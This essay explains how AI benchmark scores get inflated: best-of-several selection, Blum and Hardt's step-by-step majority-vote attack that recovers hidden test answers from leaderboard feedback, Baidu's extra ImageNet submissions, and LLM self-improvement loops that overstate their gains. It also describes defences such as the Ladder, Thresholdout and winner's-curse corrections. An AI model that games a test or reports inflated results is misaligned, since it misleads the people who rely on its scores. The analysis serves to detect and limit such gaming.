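Even Hardt, who defends benchmarks, concedes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that they serve industry's objectives and give big technology companies "a structural advantage". If more data and computation reliably raise a score, whoever can buy more of them can score higher. Koch and Peterson report that the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A large developer can also afford to test many versions of a model privately before it publishes a score, which is the main complaint about Chatbot Arena.

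Large institutions also make many of the tests. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with Koch, reports that about 12 institutions created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use. Of the benchmark authors in Baack and colleagues' collection, 43.9% worked in industry and 39% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33%. In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark that it had fully or partly created. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that AI evaluation systems exclude certain groups of people from judging the technology at all.

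The earlier arrangement wasn't open to everyone either. Edward Feigenbaum, a DARPA-funded researcher, recalled in an interview quoted by Koch and Peterson that students of a few prominent scientists were "in" and others were not. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered language processing before benchmarks as a small field centred on a few American institutions, where "everybody knew each other". Public contests gave outsiders a way to prove themselves without connections. That opportunity shrank as the winning models became more expensive, although rich laboratories would have an advantage in costly research even without leaderboards.

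### The alternatives that may have been lost

If benchmarks direct effort toward some methods, researchers may have neglected others that would eventually have worked better. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, using the biological concept of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become useful for a new purpose, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime.

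Lotfi and colleagues believe benchmarks make this harder. An established method comes with years of tuned settings, software and training recipes. Researchers with a new idea have to rebuild much of that before they can make a fair comparison, and until then their scores look poor. Lotfi and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people ask for AI that is interpretable and safe as well as capable, because interpretability and safety have no ready answer key.

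Critics of benchmarks cite several cases from the history of AI as evidence that a benchmark can favour a method with less long-term potential. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better than neural networks on the tests of the day, and many researchers switched to them, but neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. In machine translation, researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014.

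It is much less clear that the benchmarks caused the delay. Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1997, so the tests may have correctly identified the better method for the time. Benchmarks also helped revive neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking results on a familiar benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such tests. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation.

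These examples are also limited to neglected ideas that eventually succeeded. They can show that a good idea was delayed, but they can't reveal good ideas that researchers abandoned for good, because those have no later success to identify them. Most abandoned ideas probably deserved to be abandoned, but nobody knows how many did not.

Larger studies avoid relying on famous cases, but they don't measure benchmark gaming directly. Lotfi and colleagues cite research showing that the themes of AI research have narrowed in recent years and that private-sector work tends to be less diverse. They also cite an analysis of 65 million papers and patents, which found that small teams more often disrupted existing lines of work and large teams more often developed them. Neither result separates the effect of benchmarks from the effects of money, hardware and the success of deep learning.

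A direct test of whether benchmarks misdirect research would compare similar groups of researchers working with and without pressure to compete on them. Lotfi and colleagues propose long-term funding and separate publication venues for work that can't yet be compared on standard tests. A funder that chose among promising but unfashionable projects by lottery could later compare the ones it funded with the ones it didn't. Judging by machine translation, an answer might take nearly twenty years.

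## The case that a gamed score can guide research but not vouch for a model

Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo (2026), in *Compass and certificate*, argues that the defenders and critics of benchmarks are both right, because they have different uses of the same score in mind. A developer who wants to know whether a change helped needs the score to rank two versions of a model correctly. Someone deciding whether a model is fit for release needs its absolute score to be meaningful. Koyejo compares a benchmark used to steer development to a compass, and one used to support approval to a certificate. He considers it a mistake to use a score produced for steering to approve a model without further evidence.

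His main evidence is a 2019 re-test of ImageNet by Ben Recht and colleagues, in which every model was less accurate on new photographs but the ranking barely changed. Koyejo calls this "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". It shows that models can keep their ranking when their scores fall, but other benchmarks and other kinds of pressure may give different results.

### Formative and summative evaluation

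Koyejo takes his distinction from Michael Scriven, one of the founders of evaluation as an academic discipline. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) traces it to a 1960s dispute over how to assess school courses. Lee Cronbach thought evaluation did more good when it improved a course still in development than when it judged a finished one. Scriven replied in 1967 that judging the finished course could matter just as much, and he named the two activities formative and summative evaluation. In *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*, Scriven says that formative evaluation aims to improve a thing and summative evaluation to support a decision about what to do with it. Clinton and Hattie repeat Robert Stake's example of a soup, which gets a formative evaluation when the cook tastes it and a summative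 one when the guests do.

Clinton and Hattie argue that no test is inherently formative (used to guide improvement) or summative (used to judge the result), because people can interpret any test for either purpose. Koyejo similarly advises asking which decision a benchmark is valid for, rather than whether it is valid.

Some of Scriven's other views fit this case less well. He separates ranking, which shows who is better, from grading, which gives an absolute level such as "competent" or "unacceptably low". For feedback to university teachers, which is formative, he says grading is generally more useful, though it is better to provide both. A developer can need a level too, because knowing that the new version beats the old one isn't enough to decide whether it is good enough to move on to another problem. Koyejo partly allows for this. He says developers usually read scores as a direction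 and outside decision-makers usually read them as a level, but that the standard depends on the purpose.

Koyejo and Scriven also disagree about how rigorous formative evaluation needs to be. Koyejo writes that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal, even a partly gamed one". Scriven warned in 1991 that formative evaluation with lower standards was "all too likely to send the mission in the wrong direction". Who is right probably depends on the kind of error. If a score is merely noisy, a developer will keep some useless changes and reject some good ones, but the changes it keeps should help on average. If the scorer has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, the developer will keep selecting for it, and repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

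### Construct validity

A certificate also needs construct validity, which Raji and colleagues doubted that tests of general ability have. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves no gaming. Students sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle problems with larger numbers.

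Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review papers that introduced 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission also makes scores a less reliable guide for research, since a reader who doesn't know the margin of error can't tell whether a small difference in rank is real.

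*The Benchmarking Epistemology* puts the general point as a formula, M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion to be drawn. The scores alone do not imply the conclusion, and different conclusions need different assumptions. WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, can help researchers track whether their methods are improving. A government choosing a forecasting model must also assume that the scores reflect the consequences of acting on the forecasts. The model with the lowest average error could still miss more floods than other models.

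*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives a criterion for when benchmark evidence is enough to make a decision. It groups together cases with identical evidence, and the benchmark is complete for that decision if the right action is the same for every case within each group. If a group is mixed, meaning its cases call for different actions, the evidence lacks some necessary information. Suppose two customer-service models both score 90%, but one makes mistakes about opening hours and the other gives out customers' addresses. A company should release only the first model, so the score isn't enough to decide. Gaming also creates mixed groups, because an inflated 90% looks the same as an accurate one.

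### Who pays for a mistake

Koyejo's strongest reason for holding a certificate to a higher standard is that its errors harm people other than the developer. A developer who misreads a score during development may pursue a gain that isn't real and waste a training run. If a model passes an approval test before it is ready, the harm falls on users who had no part in the testing.

A company buying a model can try it in a small pilot first. Regulators have less freedom to do this. Many of their tools, such as recalls and liability, work only after harm has occurred, and companies will optimise against any threshold a rule sets. Koyejo concludes that regulators need the most trustworthy evidence and have the fewest ways to compensate when they lack it.

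His account of what the developer loses fits a private test better than a public leaderboard. When hundreds of groups follow the same benchmark, its flaws can waste the time of people who never chose it. Koyejo accepts that a distorted compass "sends a whole field up the wrong hill". He also co-wrote the position paper by Lotfi and colleagues, who worry that benchmarks undervalue some ideas even when the ranking is accurate. One of their examples is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning, so the example shows at most that a good idea was nearly rejected.

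### How practitioners use scores

People who work with AI seem to treat the two uses differently. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to act on.

In research, a benchmark score was often enough. One interviewee said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". Product and policy staff wanted more evidence, and many built their own tests or relied on people trying the model. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. A doctoral student working on medical AI said that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. Speech recognition was an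 exception, because its usual measure, the word error rate, is close to what users care about.

Interviewees also said that a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it approved. This makes sense where gaming is common, because gaming raises scores. A high score may reflect either ability or gaming, while a low score is harder to dismiss unless the test itself went wrong.

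A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing two people. On this view, a score can guide research only within one project, a narrower claim than Koyejo's. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the study included few people who had rejected benchmarks. Koyejo co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for his argument.

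### A worked case: Humanity's First Exam

Even when nobody has cheated, a leaderboard score can be far from the level of performance a user needs to know. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names or layout.

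The researchers put each question to each model six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. For their stricter score, they calculate the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, then multiply those chances across the four questions in a family. Passing a family therefore takes 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its usual score on that question is 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the mistake.

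The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Results for five of the 18 models show how the gap grows:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

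If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would pass only about 61% of the families. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt.

The stricter measure hardly changed the ranking. Two neighbouring pairs swapped places, including Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two models that had tied no longer did. Someone who only wants the best model would choose the same one under either measure, but a company whose automated process breaks down after a single mistake would learn much more from the stricter scores.

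How Kelly and colleagues counted refusals had a similar effect. They treated them as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which alone lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points. When they counted every refusal, cut-off answer and software error as correct, only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks.

This illustrates Koyejo's distinction well but is a weak test of it. Both columns come from the same answers, so similar rankings are unsurprising, and the experiment did not involve gaming. The 86% is also not an estimate of reliability on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time on a single try, but nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

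### Three questions that decide the dispute

Koyejo's position fails if gaming changes how models rank as well as their scores. He acknowledges that contamination, saturation and unequal amounts of training on the test task can all do this. Comparisons inside one company are safer, because a developer who trains two versions on the same data knows that both had the same training on the test task. Readers of a public leaderboard don't know how much of that training each company's model had. A gamed leaderboard could therefore mislead its readers while developers' own comparisons remained useful, provided the developers had not overfitted to the test.

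How much each camp has right depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Does the order of models survive gaming? Researchers can check by scoring the same models on new questions, or by giving every model the same practice before the test. If the order changes a great deal, the score is unreliable even as a compass.

2. Do the methods transfer? The argument that tricks die out depends on this. Even an accurate ranking of models doesn't answer it, because greater computing power alone can put a model first.

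3. Can rules limit the damage? *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes PeerBench, a supervised test with sealed runs, a regularly renewed stock of questions and delayed publication. It would sit alongside open benchmarks, so researchers could keep their compass while buyers and regulators relied on something closer to a certificate. Koyejo points out that certificates already exist in fields such as aviation and medical devices, but that nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems. Secrecy would make it harder to cram for such a test, but its designers would still have to show that the scores predict how a model behaves in use.

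## How repeated submissions inflate a score

A developer who tests several versions of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a higher score partly through luck, an effect called regressional Goodhart. A developer who uses earlier scores to build the next submission can gain much more. Statisticians have worked out how large both effects can get and how a benchmark's organiser can limit them.

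### Choosing the best of several variants

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version's true accuracy on such questions is 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the ten errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the largest averages 1.54 standard errors. The highest score will then be about 82.8% on average, which is 2.8 points too high. With 27 versions, the largest error averages 2.0 standard errors, and the highest score is about 3.6 points too high.

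The gain grows slowly after that, to about 4.5 points with a hundred versions and about 5.8 with a thousand. Adding questions does more to limit the gain, since a test four times as long halves it.

Variants of one model are rarely independent, because they tend to fail on the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together, so it gives none of them an advantage. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1−ρ). For example, if two versions with 80% accuracy were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on 32% of the questions. If any two of the ten versions differ in this way on only 8%, the correlation is 0.75, and the best of ten gains 1.4 points instead of 2.8.

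In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this overlap in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each model wrote four new versions at a time and compared them with the current one on the same questions. All four versions shared between 40% and 56% of the variance in measurement error. By the formula above, luck would inflate the chosen version's score about two-thirds to three-quarters as much as it would if the versions were independent.

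Variants also differ in real quality, so the highest score is partly deserved. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten versions are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the measurement error. The winner will lead the average score by about 3.9 points, half from real quality and half from luck. The developer has found a better model, but its score overstates its accuracy by about 2 points.

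A harmful change can also look like an improvement. Hu and Tang consider a change that lowers true accuracy by one standard error of the comparison. It will still appear to help about one time in six. If the standard error is 1.8 points, the model has become 1.8 points worse, but in those cases it appears to have improved by about 0.9 points on average.

### Building a score out of random answers

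So far the developer has only picked a winner at the end. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets more out of the same number of submissions by combining them. The attacker has no model and doesn't need to read a single question. In a slightly stronger form than theirs, it works like this on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and note each score.
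2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, reverse every answer in it.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 400 lists now give.

A list of random answers scores 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 points. Half the lists score above 50% by chance, and step 2 flips the answers in the others, so they score as far above 50% as they had scored below it. The average distance of a normal error from zero is 0.80 standard errors, so the lists now score about 50.63% on average.

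Each list alone is barely better than guessing, but the majority vote combines 400 small advantages. On any one question, the expected number of correct votes is 400 × 0.5063, or about 202.5, with a standard deviation of 10. That is a quarter of a standard deviation above a 200-vote tie. Under a normal approximation, the majority is correct about 60% of the time, so the final submission scores about 60%.

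For k submissions and n questions, the same calculation gives an excess of about √(k/n)/π, as long as the excess is small. For comparison, the table also shows what the attacker would get by keeping the best of the random lists.

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 69.3% |

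The true accuracy of every submission in the table is 50%. Blum and Hardt showed this by hiding 12,000 random answers and using only 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The attack's score on those 4,000 kept improving, while the same submissions did no better than chance on the other 8,000. In a lecture in *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2023) use a vote weighted by each list's score and report an overestimate of about 10 points for 100 submissions against 1,000 questions, the same ratio as 400 submissions to 4,000 questions.

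Rounding the scores gives little protection unless it is very coarse. Blum and Hardt proved that, on a test of n questions, the attack works even with errors of up to 1/√n in the reported scores, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. The competition platform Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time.

### How fast the error can grow

If a developer chooses all k submissions before seeing any score, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of any score differing from its submission's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test questions. With 4,000 questions and 95% confidence, a single score will be within 2.1 points of the true accuracy, and 400 scores will all be within 3.5 points. The possible error grows in proportion to √(log k / n), so hundreds of extra submissions add little to it.

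The majority vote exceeds this limit because its last submission depends on the earlier scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) state in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error for k adaptive submissions on n questions is of order √(k/n). To keep that error constant, an organiser who expects ten times as many submissions needs ten times as many questions. If the submissions were fixed in advance, a small increase in questions would be enough.

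Their paper also shows that the attack is weaker when each question has many possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 categories is almost never right, so its score reveals little about the hidden labels. They prove that with m possible answers, no attack can gain more than roughly √(k/(mn)) in the range that matters most. Their own efficient attack gains about √(k/(m²n)).

They tested a practical version of the attack on 50,000 ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. To make the task easier, the attacker started with a good model, concentrated on the images where its predictions were least certain, and chose only among the answers it rated most likely. After 5,000 submissions, the best attack had inflated accuracy by about 3 points. At the same ratio of submissions to questions, the vote on yes-or-no questions gains about 10 points.

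These are limits on what an attacker could do, but ordinary researchers don't submit random answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than the worst-case theory suggests.

### Systems that tune themselves

Automated hill-climbing can produce large errors even when no one is attacking the test, particularly if the test is small. Hu and Tang let Qwen language models improve their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic and solving arithmetic problems. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same questions, and the researchers held back 600 others to measure true accuracy.

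When the program used 16 questions to choose among rewrites, the final score exceeded accuracy on the held-back questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. The program was therefore choosing mainly among harmful changes, and selecting a change because of a lucky score does the most damage in that situation.

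These loops didn't always make the models worse, and many of the first rewrites helped a great deal, but the reported size of the gain was wrong. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a related remedy for developers who search for the best prompt. They set aside a pool of questions and split it many times, using one part to choose among the shortlisted prompts and the other to score the choice. The average score over the splits estimates how well the whole selection procedure works on new questions. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reporting the winning prompt's score instead could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

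### The Ladder

A competition's organiser can't decide how the entrants use their scores, but can decide how much to tell them. Blum and Hardt's proposal, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it is clearly better than the team's previous best:

1. Before the competition, the organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. When a team submits, the organiser calculates the accuracy without showing it.
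3. If the accuracy exceeds the team's displayed score by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and displays the result.
4. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again.

Suppose a team's displayed score is 80%. A submission with 80.7% accuracy doesn't change it, and the team doesn't learn whether that submission was slightly better or much worse. A submission with 81.4% accuracy raises the displayed score to 81%. The next one must exceed 82% to raise it again, so 81.9% would leave it at 81%.

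The Ladder works because it limits how much information a team can receive. With steps of one point, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. Lecture notes by So (2017), in *Leaderboards*, describe a team's possible histories as a tree that branches whenever the display could change. Anyone who knew the team's strategy could list every submission in the tree before seeing the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to all of them. The tree is small enough for the resulting bound to be useful.

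The Ladder's guarantee limits leaderboard error, which Blum and Hardt define as the largest gap at any time between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With k submissions, n test examples and a suitable step size, this error is very likely to be at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n) in the worst case. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the Ladder and improved the bound's dependence on test size from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

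This guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. For 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the theorem allows an error of roughly 20 points, twice the gain from the majority vote. The guarantee is more useful when there are many submissions, since a million would raise the allowed error by only about 5 points.

In practice the Ladder did far better than the theorem guarantees. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to exploit it, the error was no larger than expected from the best of k random lists. They tested a version that doesn't need a preset step size. It updates the displayed score when a new submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them.

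They also applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The final rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, except that a few neighbouring entries in the top ten swapped places. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this tested whether the Ladder would disrupt rankings that were already reliable.

The Ladder puts honest teams at a disadvantage because it hides small real improvements as well as lucky ones. Speech recognition advanced through many small gains, and researchers following such a leaderboard would have to measure most of those gains on their own data. The Ladder also assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis, found that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest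 running a separate Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which avoids this assumption.

### The reusable holdout

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, addresses the more general problem of checking many ideas on the same held-out data. Their method, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the training score and learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they are far apart, the researcher sees the holdout score with random noise added, which uses one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops returning scores.

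The method comes from differential privacy, a branch of computer science that protects personal records. An analysis is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Here the records are test questions. If no single question much affects what the researcher learns, the researcher can't fit a model closely to the quirks of those questions. Researchers can therefore query the holdout an enormous number of times, provided that the training score is misleading for only a limited number of those queries. That limit can grow almost as fast as the square of the holdout's size.

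Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data, in which the measurements had no relation to the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 measurements and a label. A simulated analyst selected measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and the analyst using it still found a good classifier in a second test, where 20 of the measurements did help predict the label.

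Hardt considers the Ladder more accurate for leaderboards, where people mostly want to know the best score so far. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a 2026 paper on self-improving AI agents, describes a method that limits feedback further. The agent learns only whether its change passed the test, and the method divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions.

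All these methods require an organiser who keeps the answers secret and controls every score. They can't protect a benchmark whose questions and answers anyone can download, because developers can score their models themselves as often as they like.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The ImageNet contest did have such an organiser, and its main protection was a limit of two submissions a week. A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu broke that limit. ImageNet (2015) announced that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March.

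Baidu's paper *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) claimed a record top-5 error of 4.58%, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the system's five best guesses. The best earlier results were 4.82% from Google and 4.94% from Microsoft, so Baidu led Google by 0.24 percentage points.

Part of that lead could come from reporting the luckiest of many submissions. The test had 100,000 images, according to AIwire (2015), so the standard error of a 4.58% error rate is about 0.07 points. If the 200 submissions had been equally good and independent, the lowest measured error rate would have been about 0.18 points below the true rate on average. Variants of one system share many of their mistakes, so the real effect of picking the best score was probably smaller.

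Under the rule, the team could have made two submissions a week, or 48 over the same period. The best of 48 independent submissions gains about 0.15 points, so by this calculation the extra submissions added only about 0.03 points. The calculation leaves out anything the team may have gained by learning from earlier scores. ImageNet described both routes: choosing the best of many similar systems, and using test results to decide which methods to develop. It said the choice among similar systems could give "a small but potentially significant advantage".

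The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They asked the company not to enter the challenge or use the test server for 12 months, because any new system might build on what the company had learned from the extra submissions. The team apologised for a "mistake" and added a note to its paper. Baidu dismissed Ren Wu, who had led the work. Wu called the accusation of cheating "baseless", AIwire reported.

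Most of Baidu's improvement over earlier systems was probably real. The winner of the 2014 contest had an error of 6.66%, about 2.1 points higher than Baidu's, and selection among 200 submissions could explain less than a tenth of that difference. But the extra submissions cast doubt on whether Baidu was ahead of Google and Microsoft, as its record required.

### The winner's curse on a whole leaderboard

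The same kind of luck inflates the leader's score even if every developer submits only once. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 language-model benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues began with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 software projects. Their snapshot of the leaderboard had 173 entries, each pairing a model with a harness, and two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

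They used a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test by resampling the old one:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the entries on those tasks and find the new winner.
3. Subtract that winner's score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a shorter test has more noise than the full one.

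An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. That works poorly when several entries are nearly tied, because it treats the small gaps between their scores as real when they are partly luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so the small gaps have less influence on which entry wins.

The method assumes that the group of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from the same source. It allows the models' results on any one task to be correlated. The proof that it removes most of the bias also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. SWE-bench tasks from the same project are unlikely to be independent, so the researchers tried two other resampling methods that account for the projects. These changed the correction for first place by less than a tenth of a point.

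Corrections for first place across the 14 benchmarks ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Correction for first place (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
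| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

The last column comes from the same resampling. For each entry, Xu and colleagues recorded how often it took each rank and found the range of ranks that covered at least 80% of the resamples. Entries belong to the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. The leading tier contained 13 of the 173 entries. It grows to 24 entries if the ranges must cover at least 95% of the resamples, and to 29 at 99%.

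Xu and colleagues want leaderboards to adopt a format called RULER, which shows the corrected scores, rank probabilities, ranges and tiers beside the usual ranking. To check the corrections, they split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before correction and by 0.73 points after it.

The bootstrap can also correct too much when one model is far ahead. In a simulated contest between two models 10 points apart, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the bootstrap subtracted about 0.18. Longer tests would reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

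RULER corrects only for selection among the entries on the leaderboard. It can't account for versions that a developer tested privately and left out, or for errors caused by contamination and adaptive submissions.

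## What happened when heavily used benchmarks were re-tested

In the worst case, repeated submissions can inflate a score by many percentage points. By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years, often tuning them on the same images they used to score them. If ordinary research causes severe overfitting, it should have shown up on these two benchmarks.

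### New images for old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected every one that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture. The final set had 10,000 images, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

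Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. By the looser top-5 measure, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, which cancelled about five years of progress. But the ranking barely changed, as these five ImageNet models illustrate:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
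| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well, with new accuracy at about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model that led another by five points on the old images therefore led by about five and a half on the new ones. Later models' scores also fell slightly less than earlier models' scores. Adaptive overfitting should have produced the opposite result, because researchers had more chances to fit the later models to the test.

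On CIFAR-10 the slope was even steeper, at 1.69. This may be partly because models that score close to 100% have little room to differ, and a harder test spreads their scores out. That effect could hide a small amount of overfitting, but probably not enough to explain the main result.

### Overfitting or harder images

Accuracy could have fallen because overfitting had inflated the old scores, because the new images differed from the old ones, or because the new sample was unlucky. Recht and colleagues could rule out bad luck, because chance would typically move a score on 10,000 images by less than one point. They attributed most of the fall to differences in the images. However, they admitted that they couldn't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount, since that would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged.

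To test how much the choice of images matters, they built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. The main set, which they matched to the original ImageNet, had an average selection frequency of 73%, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In a set with an average of 85%, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower. The third set used the ten most frequently selected images in each class and averaged 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher on these clearer pictures than on the original.

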